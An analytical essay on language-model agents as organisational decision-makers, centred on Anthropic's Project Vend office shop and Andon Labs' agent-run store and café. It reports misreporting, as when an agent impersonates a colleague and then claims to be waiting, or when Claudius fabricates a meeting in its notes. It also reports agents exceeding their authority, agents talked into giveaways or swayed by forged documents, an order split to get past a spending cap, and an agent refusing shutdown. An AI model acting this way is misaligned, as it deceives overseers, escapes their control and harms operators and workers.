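# Can combinations of existing software tools act as autonomous organisational decision-makers?

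## What counts as an organisational decision, and what these systems are made of

Organisations have let software make routine decisions for decades. A stock program reorders paper when supplies fall below a set number, and a trading program sells when a price crosses a preset limit. A firm can now connect such programs to a language model, the kind of software behind chat assistants. The combined system can read a request in ordinary English, check the stock, compare two suppliers and place the order. Some systems can set prices or manage staff. Anyone judging whether such a system is fit for the job needs to establish three largely independent things: whether it decides well, whether someone entitled to do so gave it the authority to decide, and whether people can check and correct what it did.

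The new component is the agent, a language model that runs in a loop, reading its situation, choosing an action, using a tool and reading the result. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), written for the Australian government, distinguishes agents by this loop, so it excludes models that answer a single prompt or fill one slot in a fixed workflow.

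On its own, the model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies its instructions, memory and tools, turns its text into actions such as database queries, and feeds the results back. An agent framework is a kit for building a harness. The harness can also produce outcomes that no model chose. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports a scan of the logs of 58 failed runs by one team of agents. In 26 of them, a content filter at the model's provider had shut down the coordinating agent, and the harness then put out a final answer that no agent had written. If that answer had been an order for goods, it would be hard to say which part of the system had made the decision to buy.

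A composite system is one or more agents joined to existing software, such as chat, stock, buying or payment systems, so that together they carry out decisions. The operator is the organisation that deploys the system and on whose behalf it acts. An organisational decision is a choice that commits the operator's money, staff, contracts or policy. A chat assistant that suggests a supplier to a buyer, who then picks one, has given advice rather than made an organisational decision.

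### One purchase order, step by step

Suppose a firm lets an agent buy office supplies for up to €500 per order, and somebody writes in the company chat that the toner is nearly gone and the printers must work on Thursday.

| Step | What happens | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The harness passes the chat message to the agent, which works out what to buy and by when | Choice |
| Stock check | The agent queries the stock database, which returns a count of three cartridges | Calculation |
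| Comparison | The agent reads two quotes, €410 for delivery on Friday and €460 for Wednesday, and picks the dearer one | Choice |
| Draft | The agent writes an order for ten cartridges | Choice |
| Spending limit | A fixed rule compares €460 with €500 | Calculation |
| Order and payment | The buying system sends the order and the payment service transfers the money | Binds the firm |
| Record | The accounts system stores the order and the receipt | Calculation |

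Only the order and payment bind the firm, and the software that carries them out makes no choices. By then the agent has already decided everything a human buyer would have considered: that delivery by Thursday matters more than saving €50, and that ten cartridges are enough. The spending limit prevents some bad choices, but it only checks the order total against the limit, and the agent supplies that total. An agent could get a €900 order past the check by splitting it into two €450 orders.

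The record has a similar weakness. An entry for €460 shows that the firm bought toner but not that a cheaper quote existed, so nobody can review the choice unless the harness also stores what the agent read before it chose.

When a payment confirmation goes missing, an agent can't tell whether the payment went through, and it may pay twice if it tries again. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 benchmark, LIMBO, in which leading models duplicated an action that was still in progress, or that the system had delivered a second time, in 56 to 74% of episodes. The usual remedy is to attach a unique key to each request so that the receiving system can discard a second copy. In LIMBO, this cut duplicates from 28% to 4%. The remedy is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software because the model rewrites the request each time. If the firm derives the key from the wording of the order, a reworded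 retry gets a new key, and the receiving system accepts it as a new request.

### How much the system may do alone

The same toner agent can work with four degrees of autonomy. It can recommend a supplier and leave the buyer to place the order. It can act after approval, preparing the whole order and holding it at an approval gate until a person approves it. A gate can also apply a fixed rule, as the spending limit does. It can act alone within limits, placing orders under €500 without review and passing larger ones to a person, which is called escalation. Or it can set the limits, for instance by raising €500 to €800 or deciding how much other agents may spend. A lead agent, which sets goals for other agents, assigns their work or approves it, can come close to this last degree. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, tried a manager agent in its office shop.

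Scales of this sort are much older than language models. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces them to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank developed for remote-controlled undersea work. More recently, *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks agents by the user's role, from directing every action to only watching. Because this scale tracks the user's involvement, it has no separate level for a system that changes its own spending limit. That distinction matters a great deal to an organisation, because a fixed budget limits how much an unsupervised agent can lose.

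Feng and colleagues also argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability, since a developer can make a very capable agent ask permission before every action or let a weak one run unattended on a simple task. Firms mostly chose cautious designs in mid-2026. Reid and colleagues consulted marketplaces, insurers, financial firms and startups, and found two main patterns: in-house assistants whose output a person or a test can check, and customer-facing agents with narrow tasks and strict rules. They had not yet seen a firm deliberately connect agents across several business functions. Their sample was small and selective, so it can't rule out bolder deployments elsewhere.

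Capability is also different from delegated authority, which is permission to make stated kinds of decision within stated limits, given by someone entitled to grant it. Wang and colleagues describe a trial in a simulated software company in which an agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it opened the user administration page and renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to somebody else and reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. The login allowed the agent to rename the account, but the task did not authorise it to do so. A firm that gives an agent a login therefore still has to decide what the agent is authorised to do with it.

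The reverse is also possible. A finance director may authorise a purchasing agent in writing to spend €5,000 a month, but if the agent's model regularly treats the price of one cartridge as the price of a box, many of its authorised orders will be wrong.

Wang and colleagues define the distinction formally. A task consists of a goal G, a set of conditions I that must stay true, a set of authorised actions A and a budget B. A run completes the task if G holds at the end, and does so compliantly only if every action also belonged to A and the conditions in I held wherever they applied. Checking only the final state therefore can't show whether a completed run was compliant.

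Human organisations have long limited authority by preventing any one person from both starting and approving a large payment. Reid and colleagues recommend extending this safeguard to agents, and add that an agent created by another should generally receive only some of its parent's permissions. The safeguard fails if an agent sets its own limits, because it is then approving its own requests.

### Two senses of "decision-maker"

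In the toner example, the agent is a decision-maker in the sense that it, rather than a person, selected the supplier. In a more demanding sense, a decision-maker is somebody who can answer for the choice, give reasons for it and take the blame. A buyer at a firm is usually a decision-maker in both senses, but software can select a supplier without being able to answer for the choice. Much of the disagreement over whether AI "makes decisions" comes from people using the term in different senses.

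In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Christian List (2021) uses companies to examine the demanding sense. He holds that a company is an agent in its own right, distinct from its staff. On his account, an agent needs states that represent how the world is, states that represent how it should be, and a capacity to act on both. A company can meet these conditions through its organisation, and an AI system through electronics. List even describes companies as AI systems whose hardware is social.

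Agency of this kind is not enough to make something responsible, since animals have it and are not responsible for what they do. List also requires that the agent can judge its choices as right or wrong and respond to that judgement, that it has the information to do so, and that it controls what it does. He thinks a well-organised company can meet these conditions, since it has compliance departments and ethics committees, and can exchange reasons with outsiders who challenge it. He sees no barrier in principle to an AI system meeting them too, but wrote in 2021 that existing ones did not. Current language models can produce a moral justification for nearly anything on request, but it is not clear that this is the capacity he had in mind.

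List wants to avoid what philosophers call a responsibility gap. In 1987 the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* sank in the English Channel, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet the law held no individual responsible to a degree that matched the harm, and it did not treat the company itself as the culprit. List expects the same problem with autonomous software, which may do harm even when its designers, owners and users have all taken due care. He would therefore allow such systems in high-stakes settings only if they are fit to bear responsibility themselves or their legal representatives take it on.

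*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability*, a published comment on List's paper, disputes the parallel between companies and AI systems. A company is made up of people, some of whom agreed to answer for it when they took their posts, and an AI system has no such members. The developer of a medical tool that keeps learning loses contact with it after the sale, and the hospital that bought it can't follow every change, so no one controls the tool as a board controls a company. Making someone liable anyway would burden a person who, by List's own assumption, isn't fully to blame. List had granted part of this argument, writing in a footnote that humans constitute companies but only cause AI systems. He denies that this difference weakens his claim that the people involved may not be responsible for everything the software does. He argues that designers and operators influence a system's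 actions, but that their own attitudes and actions don't determine what it does.

The objection seems strong to me for a product that changes hands and then changes itself.

It has less force against a system that places orders for a firm, because that system has an operator, normally a company whose directors have already accepted the role. The comment reaches a similar conclusion, that the most plausible liability rule its author can envisage would hold those who answer for a company responsible for what its software does. Even if the operator answers for everything, a practical difficulty remains. *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles* (Xian, Gabison and colleagues, 2025) compares companies with systems of agents. It assigns oversight of a company to its directors, but oversight of an agent system to the creators of the platform it runs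 on. Where that holds, the firm that answers for a purchase is not the one best placed to oversee the software.

### Why long chains of decisions are hard

The toner order took seven steps, but purchasing for a whole year takes many thousands, and the chance of at least one error grows quickly with the number of steps. If the steps are independent and each succeeds with probability p, then all N steps succeed with probability pᴺ. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) gives the standard figures for 100 steps. All of them succeed about 37% of the time if each step is 99% reliable, and about 90% of the time if each is 99.9% reliable.

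*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) gives a more optimistic reading of the same formula. Solved for length, the formula shows that a system has an even chance of completing ln 0.5 / ln p steps, which is 69 steps at 99% accuracy per step and 693 at 99.9%. An improvement of less than one percentage point per step, which would look trivial on a short test, lets the system complete tasks ten times longer with the same chance of success.

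An error often doesn't ruin the run, as assumed so far, because a person notices the wrong quantity and amends the order before the van leaves. Wang and colleagues model a run as clean, contaminated or permanently failed. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a contaminated run has a 5% chance of failing permanently. Without any repair, about one run in ten has not failed after 100 steps. If contaminated runs also have a 25% chance per step of returning to clean, about six in ten have not failed, even though the agent makes new errors at the same 3% rate. The numbers are illustrative, but they show why an operator may gain more from catching errors than from buying a slightly better model.

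Agents don't seem to be good at catching errors. In 95 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, the original error typically entered about a fifth of the way through. In 72% of the runs, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. No response in any run removed the error. These findings call for caution because a language model annotated the runs, and a sample of failures leaves out the runs in which repair worked.

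Real errors aren't independent either, and the dependence can make a chain of tasks more or less likely to succeed than independence would predict. *APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on chains of up to 20 linked software tasks, such as renewing an expired login and then fetching a figure. Multiplying the success rates of the single tasks predicted that 41.4% of the 20-task chains would succeed. The actual rate was 74.4%, excluding two groups of chains that contained nearly all the cases no model passed. Part of the gap comes from the grading, which doesn't recheck every intermediate step. The rest plausibly arises because a model that copes with the early part of a job tends to cope with the later part.

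Errors also cluster. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time overall but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit, though harder tasks may account for some of that drop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, treats independent errors as a useful but unconfirmed starting assumption, and predicts that outcomes will split between runs that go well and runs that fail badly. An average success rate would then be of little use to an operator, because it would describe neither kind of run.

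Researchers have used data on task length to study how an agent's chance of failure changes during a task. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent faces a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. In 2026 he concluded that the chance probably falls as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that curves of success against task length can't establish whether it does. If some tasks are easier than others, agents tend to fail the harder ones early, leaving mostly easier tasks, so the average failure rate drops even when no single run becomes safer. Repeated runs of the same task can distinguish between the two explanations.

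Systems can complete very long chains of steps under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system that completed the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, with an error rate per step that stayed stable as the puzzle grew. But every move in that puzzle has a right answer that a program can verify, unlike the choice between a cheap supplier and a punctual one.

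Reliability means how often a system decides acceptably over many runs and unusual conditions, as distinct from how well its best run goes. Systems with similar best runs can differ widely in reliability. When Wan and colleagues gave each model five attempts at every task, the models solved between 85.4% and 92.3% of tasks at least once, but between 42.2% and 86.1% all five times. A programmer can run an agent five times and keep the best result, but a firm cannot do the same when each run sends an order to a supplier.

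## Anthropic's office shop and its manager agent

In March 2025 Anthropic gave a language model a small shop to run in its San Francisco office. Anthropic ran the trial, called Project Vend, with Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems, using real money and customers. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices, decided when to reorder and answered customers. These are organisational decisions, though small ones, and both companies have described in detail how the decisions went wrong.

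### A refrigerator, a chat channel and some helpers

The first report, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), describes a system built on the model Claude Sonnet 3.7. Anthropic instructed the model to act as the owner of a vending business and make a profit, and warned it that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero. The harness let it search the web, send emails, change the prices on the iPad that served as a till, and keep notes, which it needed because the shop's full history was too long to read at once. Customers, nearly all of them Anthropic employees, wrote to Claudius on the chat service Slack and paid through Venmo, a payment app.

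Andon Labs' staff stocked the refrigerator for an hourly fee. They also acted as the wholesaler without telling Claudius, and its emails reached no one outside the experiment. The Russian newspaper article *Нейросеть за прилавком* (Vedomosti, 2026) reports that the researchers kept Claudius away from real suppliers as a precaution, and that Claudius tried several times to make deals illegal in the United States.

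Anthropic's video, transcribed on Learning Library, follows a typical order. An employee asks on Slack for Swedish candy. Claudius searches for it, emails wholesalers, quotes a price and waits for the customer to agree before ordering. Andon Labs' staff collect the parcel and load the machine, and Claudius tells the customer that the candy is ready. People therefore handled every item the shop bought, but their job was to carry out the agent's orders, not to judge whether the orders made commercial sense.

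Andon Labs' founders, Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund, described the shop's origins in *Reality*, a Latent Space podcast interview. They built the first version in about three days from the code of Vending-Bench, their simulated vending business. They expected Claudius to study sales figures and adjust the range of snacks, but employees used Slack to request odd items, most famously cubes of tungsten, a very dense metal. Much of the job thus became bargaining with customers. Petersson thinks the model was badly suited to this because it had been trained as an assistant that does whatever people ask.

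### The first phase lost money

The first phase ran from 13 March to 17 April, according to Vedomosti. Claudius was good at finding suppliers. When somebody asked for a brand of chocolate milk, it quickly located two sellers of Dutch products. It adopted a customer's suggestion to sell special items by pre-order, and it refused requests for harmful goods. But it lost money, and Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run such a shop.

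The largest single loss came from the metal cubes. Claudius quoted prices without researching them, bought many cubes and offered them below cost. The harness was partly to blame, since the stock system didn't show what the shop had paid for each item. But that can't explain why Claudius passed up an obvious profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of the Scottish soft drink Irn-Bru, which sell online for $15. Claudius replied only that it would keep the request in mind. It also offered Coke Zero for $3 next to a staff refrigerator where the same drink was free, and kept the price after a customer pointed this out.

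Customers persuaded Claudius to give them discount codes, and some got their prices reduced afterwards because other people had received codes. It also gave away a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. When an employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount if 99% of its customers were staff, Claudius praised the point and announced that it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was offering them again. It could evidently follow the argument against discounts, but it did not keep acting on it when customers asked for them.

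Claudius also invented facts. For a time it told customers to pay into a Venmo account that didn't exist. On 31 March it reported a conversation about restocking with "Sarah" at Andon Labs, where no such person worked, and it threatened to find another restocking service when a real employee corrected it. The next morning it promised to deliver goods in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. When employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius sent many emails to Anthropic's security team. It then recorded in its notes a meeting that never happened, in which security staff explained that, as an April Fool's joke, somebody had modified it to believe it was human.

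The false note is the most troubling part of this episode for anyone who wants to run an office this way, because Claudius relied on its own notes and could base later decisions on a meeting it had invented. A manager who reviewed the notes would have found a tidy explanation and no sign that it was false.

### What changed in the second phase

Anthropic's second *Project Vend* report, published in December 2025, described a shop that was doing much better. Anthropic had replaced the model with Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, and rewritten the instructions. It had not trained a model specially for shopkeeping or added new defences against manipulation.

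Several of the new tools addressed particular failures. Claudius got customer-relationship software, which sales departments use to track customers, suppliers, deliveries and orders. The stock system now always showed what the shop had paid for each item. Claudius had previously had only search, but now it could use a web browser to check prices and delivery times on suppliers' sites. Payment links let it collect money before ordering, so a customer could no longer request something strange and then refuse to pay. It could also set itself reminders and collect feedback through online forms.

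Andon Labs also changed how the agent handled conversations. Latent Space reports that a single agent had been switching between about ten Slack threads, each with its own order and research. In the new version, parallel copies of Claudius each handled a thread and shared some memory, so that customers still seemed to be dealing with one shopkeeper.

Anthropic still gave Claudius no means of payment, so the agent had to check with a person before each purchase. This approval gate limited what Claudius could lose by buying badly, but not what it could lose by selling badly. Anthropic assigned much of the task of preventing bad sales to another agent.

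Seymour Cash was the shop's "CEO" and lead agent. Cash set Claudius targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sales at a loss, and Claudius reported back in a Slack channel for the two agents. In one message, Cash required its approval for all financial decisions and forbade any price with a margin below 50%. In the same message, Cash reported revenue of $2,649.20 against a target of $15,000 and gave the remaining gap as $12,287.25, when it was actually $12,350.80. The error is small, but a spreadsheet would have calculated the gap correctly.

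A third agent, Clothius, designed and ordered custom merchandise such as T-shirts, hats and stress balls. Many of its products made a profit, including some tungsten cubes. Andon Labs had helped by buying a laser etching machine, so it no longer had to pay others to put logos on the cubes.

The business expanded to New York and London and added a second machine in San Francisco. Weeks with a negative profit margin largely disappeared, though the shop still couldn't reliably make a profit even on its most popular items.

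### Did the manager agent help?

After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and the number of items given away halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled. A discount gives up part of the price, whereas Anthropic says these refunds and credits gave up all of it. The report gives only the proportions, not the number of each, so the net effect is unclear. If the shop had been granting hundreds of discounts and a handful of refunds, it came out ahead, but with fewer discounts and more refunds it could easily have lost more than before.

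Cash approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. It refused more than one hundred, or about 11%, so it must have approved roughly 800 or more.

An 11% refusal rate alone can't account for an 80% fall in discounts. If Claudius had requested as many discounts as it used to give, and Cash had refused them at its average rate, about 89% would have gone through. Cash may have refused discounts more often than refunds, or Claudius may have proposed fewer discounts because it now had to ask. Anthropic also credits better prompts with curbing unwise discounts, and says its employees were growing tired of pressing for them. It concludes that the shop may have begun to make money despite its CEO.

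### Two agents with the same blind spots

Anthropic attributes Cash's weakness to both agents running on the same underlying model. A second check is valuable when it catches what the first one missed. Suppose Claudius makes a bad offer in 10% of cases. If Cash misses one bad offer in ten, independently of Claudius, only 1% of cases end in a bad offer. If whatever leads Claudius to make a bad offer also leads Cash to approve it nine times in ten, 9% do, which is little better than having no manager. These figures are invented, but Cash's record of approvals looks much more like the second case.

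Backlund describes in Latent Space how Cash and Claudius came to agree over repeated exchanges. Cash would begin by insisting on margins, Claudius would answer that a particular customer was in a difficult situation and deserved a discount, and Cash would grant an exception. Cash's information was part of the problem, as well as its model, because it judged the customer's case as Claudius presented it, and Claudius had already been persuaded. A different model would have had different weaknesses but would still have read the same one-sided account.

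Andon Labs had prompted Cash to put profit first. Petersson suspects that such instructions lose their effect in long conversations between two agents, because the agents' own messages gradually make up most of what each model is reading, and both go back to behaving like helpful assistants. The agents did sometimes drift in a similar way overnight, and staff woke to find that they had been exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence" for hours. Firmer prompting eventually stopped this.

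Later experiments support the general point about shared models. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports that 18 of 30 agents that ran on the same model and started at the same time independently chose the same name for their branch of a software project. The researchers infer that when one agent makes a bad decision, others in the same position will probably make it too. They also asked groups of agents to build a computer game. The results were poor, and naming one agent CEO made little difference. Building a game is a different task from approving discounts, so this is only indirect evidence about Cash.

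The arrangement between the two shop agents worked better with newer models. By the time of the podcast, in 2026, Cash, the lead agent, was running new projects, such as selling a mystery box, while Claudius handled daily requests and quoted sensible prices without much supervision. The agents could also buy from Amazon. Cash once ordered Claudius not to make a purchase, but Claudius had already begun the checkout and read the message only after completing it. Cash replied that this was the third time Claudius had disobeyed. The order was only a chat message and was not connected to the checkout software.

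### Why a checklist did more than a boss

Anthropic counts required procedures among its most effective changes. In the first phase, Claudius tended to answer a request for a new product immediately, with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second phase, Anthropic prompted it to check both with its research tools before replying. Its prices and delivery times increased and became more realistic. Anthropic compares these procedures to bureaucracy in a human firm, where checklists preserve what the organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

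The comparison is apt, but there is a simpler reason to expect a price lookup to work better than a supervisor like Cash. Looking up a supplier's price gives the agent a fact from outside the conversation that the customer can't influence, whereas Cash gave it a second opinion from a model with the same tendencies. If a wholesaler charges $60 for a cube, an agent that has just read that price is less likely to quote $45, however persuasive the customer is.

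The procedure was still only an instruction, and an agent can be talked out of following one. Cash's rule about 50% margins had the same weakness, since Cash could waive it. A more robust version would have the checkout software reject any price below cost until a person overrode it. Project Vend gave Claudius the cost figures but, as far as Anthropic describes, no such check.

Clothius seems to have helped, which Anthropic attributes partly to a clear division of work that let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Cash's role, by contrast, overlapped with Claudius's in the area where both were weak.

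### Onions, a security guard and an election

Three incidents in the second phase went wrong in ways that better pricing wouldn't have fixed.

In the first, an engineer asked Claudius for a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Cash responded enthusiastically and proposed 400 pounds at $0.65 a pound, or $260. The customer would buy the onions elsewhere, and the two sides would settle the difference between the fixed price and the market price. Another employee then told the agents that the Onion Futures Act of 1958 bans such contracts, and Cash cancelled the plan.

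This was a failure of legal knowledge, and perhaps an odd one, since the Act is a popular piece of trivia and quite possibly appeared in the model's training data. Neither agent questioned whether the contract was legal until a person did. The deal was also poor business. If the price of onions had risen to $0.80, the top of the range Cash had found, the shop would have owed the customer $60, and if it had fallen, the customer would have owed the shop. The shop would have charged nothing for taking on this risk and sold no onions, so a cautious manager who did not know about the Act would still have had grounds to decline.

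The main problem with the job offer was that Claudius had no authority to make it. An employee reported seeing several people take items without paying. Claudius first proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it didn't know who they were. Then it offered the employee a job as its security officer at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. A colleague pointed out that the wage was illegal and that Claudius had no permission to employ anyone. Claudius withdrew the offer, saying that the hire would have needed the CEO's approval anyway.

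That reply rests on a misunderstanding of delegated authority. Cash could approve a hire only if Anthropic or Andon Labs had given it the power to hire, and the report doesn't mention that either did. An agent without that power can't get it by asking another agent that also lacks it. The approval gate on purchases didn't prevent the job offer, because making one requires only a message.

In the third incident, Claudius held a vote to name the new CEO agent. Mihir, an employee, proposed "Big Dawg". Somebody else claimed that their whole part of the organisation had voted for it, and Claudius accepted this without evidence. The name then became "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir himself had been elected chief executive. According to Anthropic, the project's overseers had to take back control and install Cash. Petersson remembers Mihir resigning the next day. He also recalls that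 a participant had earlier persuaded Claudius that Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, had pledged the votes of every Apple employee, which added 164,000 votes to one suggestion.

The first failure was in verification, because Claudius recorded claims about votes as if they were votes. An ordinary poll limited to one vote per Slack account would have prevented this without a language model. But even with an accurate count, Claudius had no authority to choose the head of the business, since it had permission only to collect suggestions for a name.

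People stopped all three mistakes. In each of the first two cases, it was a colleague who happened to be reading the channel and knew the relevant rule. An office full of AI researchers watching an amusing experiment provides much more of such oversight than most firms could count on.

### The Wall Street Journal newsroom

By late 2025 Anthropic's employees had mostly stopped trying to trick Claudius, so the company tested it in a less friendly setting. It gave reporters at the Wall Street Journal a vending kiosk, and they tested the setups from both phases. Wilkins gives the fullest secondary account in *Anthropic’s Advanced New AI Tries to Run Vending Machine, Goes Bankrupt*. Claudius began with $1,000. At first a person approved each order, and later Claudius could spend up to $80 an order on its own.

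At first, Claudius told one journalist that it would not order a PlayStation 5 under any conditions. Then the newsroom opened the Slack channel to about 70 journalists. Katherine Long, an investigative reporter, exchanged about 140 messages with Claudius and persuaded it to hold a two-hour event when everything was free. PYMNTS's *The AI Curiosity Shop Stocks Fish, Wine and Hard Lessons* (2026) reports that her argument involved getting Claudius to embrace its "communist roots". Another journalist convinced it that charging for goods broke company policy, and the free event became permanent. Claudius also ordered wine, a live fish and a PlayStation 5, which it justified as marketing, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI kiosk agent bought a PlayStation 5, ordered a live fish*.

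Cash ended the giveaway. Long responded with forged documents in which a board suspended Cash's powers and halted all for-profit sales. The Decoder reports that both agents accepted the documents without question, while Wilkins says that Cash resisted for a while before giving in. Either way, prices returned to zero. After three weeks the shop was more than $1,000 in the red, and the organisers shut it down.

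A persistent customer also has an advantage over an agent that must refuse every time. If each of 140 messages had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 94% of the time. The Decoder suggests that the length of the chat history may also have stopped Claudius from following its own rules.

The $80 spending cap applied only to orders, so it couldn't prevent the agent from giving away the whole stock by setting every price to zero. It's also unclear whether the cap worked for purchases. A PlayStation 5 costs several hundred dollars, so either a person approved that order or the cap failed to stop it, and Wilkins doesn't say which.

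The forged board papers worked much as the false election had. Cash's authority came from the people who ran the trial, yet a customer could apparently cancel it by sending a document through the same channel customers used to request snacks. An operator can prevent this fairly easily by accepting changes of authority only through a channel that customers can't write to. Making the model better at spotting forgeries is a less certain remedy. When researchers in Anthropic's 2026 experiments gave an agent four sources, one of which sometimes gave false information, newer models generally did better, but the agent could identify the unreliable source only because the others contradicted it. Cash seems to have had no second source for the board's decisions.

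Logan Graham, who leads the Anthropic team behind the project, called the newsroom result "enormous progress". The agents had resisted for a while, and Cash had reversed one giveaway without human help, but that was not enough for a business with $1,000 of capital.

*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a later newsroom trial with a different outcome, in which about 25 Fortune journalists tested Vendo, another Andon Labs agent, while it was buying supplies for a conference. One editor sent it a forged letter on hotel notepaper that named senior staff and declared a request officially approved, but Vendo refused. The reason is unclear, because the journalists had also been asking for firearms and marijuana, and Vendo may have objected to the request rather than doubted the letter. Vendo had more trouble with dozens of simultaneous requests. It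 lost track of several, recorded purchases it hadn't made, and ordered everything in a rush the night before the event.

Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to shut itself down and hand control to a person. If the journalist had no authority over it, refusing was right, and obeying would have sabotaged the purchase. But the operator then needs a way to stop the agent that doesn't depend on its consent.

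### Too many changes at once

Petersson told Fortune in June 2026 that the office shop had become so successful within six months that it was a little boring, and that he doubted humans could do much better. By then his company had also opened a store in San Francisco and a café in Stockholm, both run by agents. Petersson has an interest in promoting the office shop's success and gave no figures, but his claim is consistent with the trend in Anthropic's own results.

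Even if the shop now runs well, it's impossible to tell why from its history. Between the two reports, Anthropic changed the model twice, rewrote the prompts, added half a dozen tools and two agents, and opened new locations. Andon Labs bought the etching machine. Customers also grew bored with asking for discounts, which alone would have raised profits even if the software hadn't improved. The developers kept adjusting the system throughout, so there was no clean break between the phases. The two companies also differ on which model the shop started with. Petersson remembers it as Sonnet 3.5, while Anthropic says it was 3.7.

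Profit is also an incomplete measure of how well the agents decided. People still delivered the goods, filled the shelves and stepped in when the agents' dealings with customers went wrong, including to cancel an illegal contract and reverse an election. Anthropic does not estimate how much these interventions added to the cost of running the shop.

The newsroom trial comes closest to testing the effect of customers alone, because Anthropic sent existing setups to new customers. The profitable office shop and the ruined newsroom shop had similar software, which suggests that results in a friendly office are weak evidence of how a shop will do among people who want free goods. The comparison is still imperfect, because Claudius could make small purchases without approval in the newsroom but not in Anthropic's second phase.

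To learn more about Cash in particular, Anthropic could have introduced the manager agent first in one of the three cities where it had machines, kept the model and tools the same everywhere, and compared discounts, refunds and profit over the following weeks. Differences between the offices would have affected the comparison, but switching which cities had the manager after a month would have partly corrected for them.

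## A San Francisco store and a Stockholm café run by agents

Anthropic's office shop, a trial run with Andon Labs, sold snacks to staff from a refrigerator. In April 2026 Andon Labs put agents in charge of two businesses with their own premises and employees. An agent called Luna, which has run on several Claude models, manages Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop that sells books, candles, games and prints. Mona, which runs on Google's Gemini, manages Andon Café in Stockholm. Both agents hire people and set their hours, so the agents' mistakes can deprive workers of a day off or a job, as well as lose the business money.

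Most of what is known about the two businesses comes from Andon Labs or from journalists who interviewed its staff, though the lab has published a good deal that reflects badly on its agents. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, sees no clear purpose for the store except to market the lab. In Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the founders say they expect businesses like this to come anyway and want to run the first ones themselves while they watch every interaction.

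### What the agents controlled and what people kept

Andon Labs gave Luna $100,000, a company credit card and internet access, and told it to open a shop and run it at a profit. Mediafax's *Experiment. Pe o stradă din San Francisco a fost deschis primul magazin*, which translates part of the lab's launch post into Romanian, adds that Luna had a phone number, an email address and a view through the security cameras, and could make decisions without approval. It chose the stock, prices and opening hours. According to a Ukrainian summary of a Bloomberg report, it found painters on Yelp, instructed them by phone, paid them and left a review. It also advertised jobs, held about 20 interviews by video call with its camera off, and hired two full-time workers.

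Mona had a smaller budget, a little over $21,000, and much the same job. Business Today's *No human here, AI is the boss! Inside Stockholm’s unusual cafe* (2026) lists ordering, finances, supplier contracts and the menu among Mona's duties. Fortune (2026) reports that when the café needed a barista, its lead agent advertised the post, screened the applications, interviewed candidates by phone and made offers. Lukas Petersson, one of the lab's founders, describes this as a business with no human "decision-makers".

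People kept some responsibilities and the power to overrule the agents. The lab signed the store's three-year lease, at $7,500 a month, and obtained the permits. It formally employs everyone Luna hires, guarantees their pay, and arranges their compensation when Luna cancels a shift. News Anyway describes a monitoring program that continuously compares Luna's behaviour with its instructions and alerts the lab when Luna breaks a rule, so that staff can intervene on Slack. Petersson has said that the lab would also overrule an illegal or unethical decision. In Stockholm, his colleague Hanna Petersson said that Mona had offered the barista a good salary and that the lab would have stepped in if it hadn't.

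The German trade publication etailment, citing Der Spiegel, reports that Andon Labs had to use these powers several times because Luna did not reliably follow labour law unless the workers watched out for it themselves.

On the whole, these safeguards protect the workers better than the money. Luna can use its card without checking with a person first, whereas Claudius had to check before each purchase in the second phase of the office shop.

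### Missing shifts, surplus eggs and broken mugs

The day after the store opened, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask whether somebody could come in, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human*. Moneywise reports that Luna once arranged for a technician and an Andon Labs staff member to be at the store early on a Sunday, when the staff member wasn't working. Luna also scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, and changed the rota only after discussing it with the team.

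Ordinary scheduling software would have prevented the first of these mistakes, because it shows a day without staff as an empty row. Planning a rota takes some judgement, but a fixed rule could check every evening that someone is assigned to each opening hour.

Luna sometimes made odd decisions. It ordered 1,000 toilet covers for the staff bathroom and put the 999 spares on the shop floor. It tried to hire a painter in Afghanistan, apparently because it couldn't get past the start of Yelp's alphabetical menu of locations. Mona did no better in its first week. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes the lab's account, in which Mona ordered 120 eggs for a café without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Fresh tomatoes were spoiling too fast, so Mona ordered 22.5 kilograms of canned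 ones for the sandwiches. The baristas started a "Hall of Shame", a shelf where customers could see the strangest deliveries.

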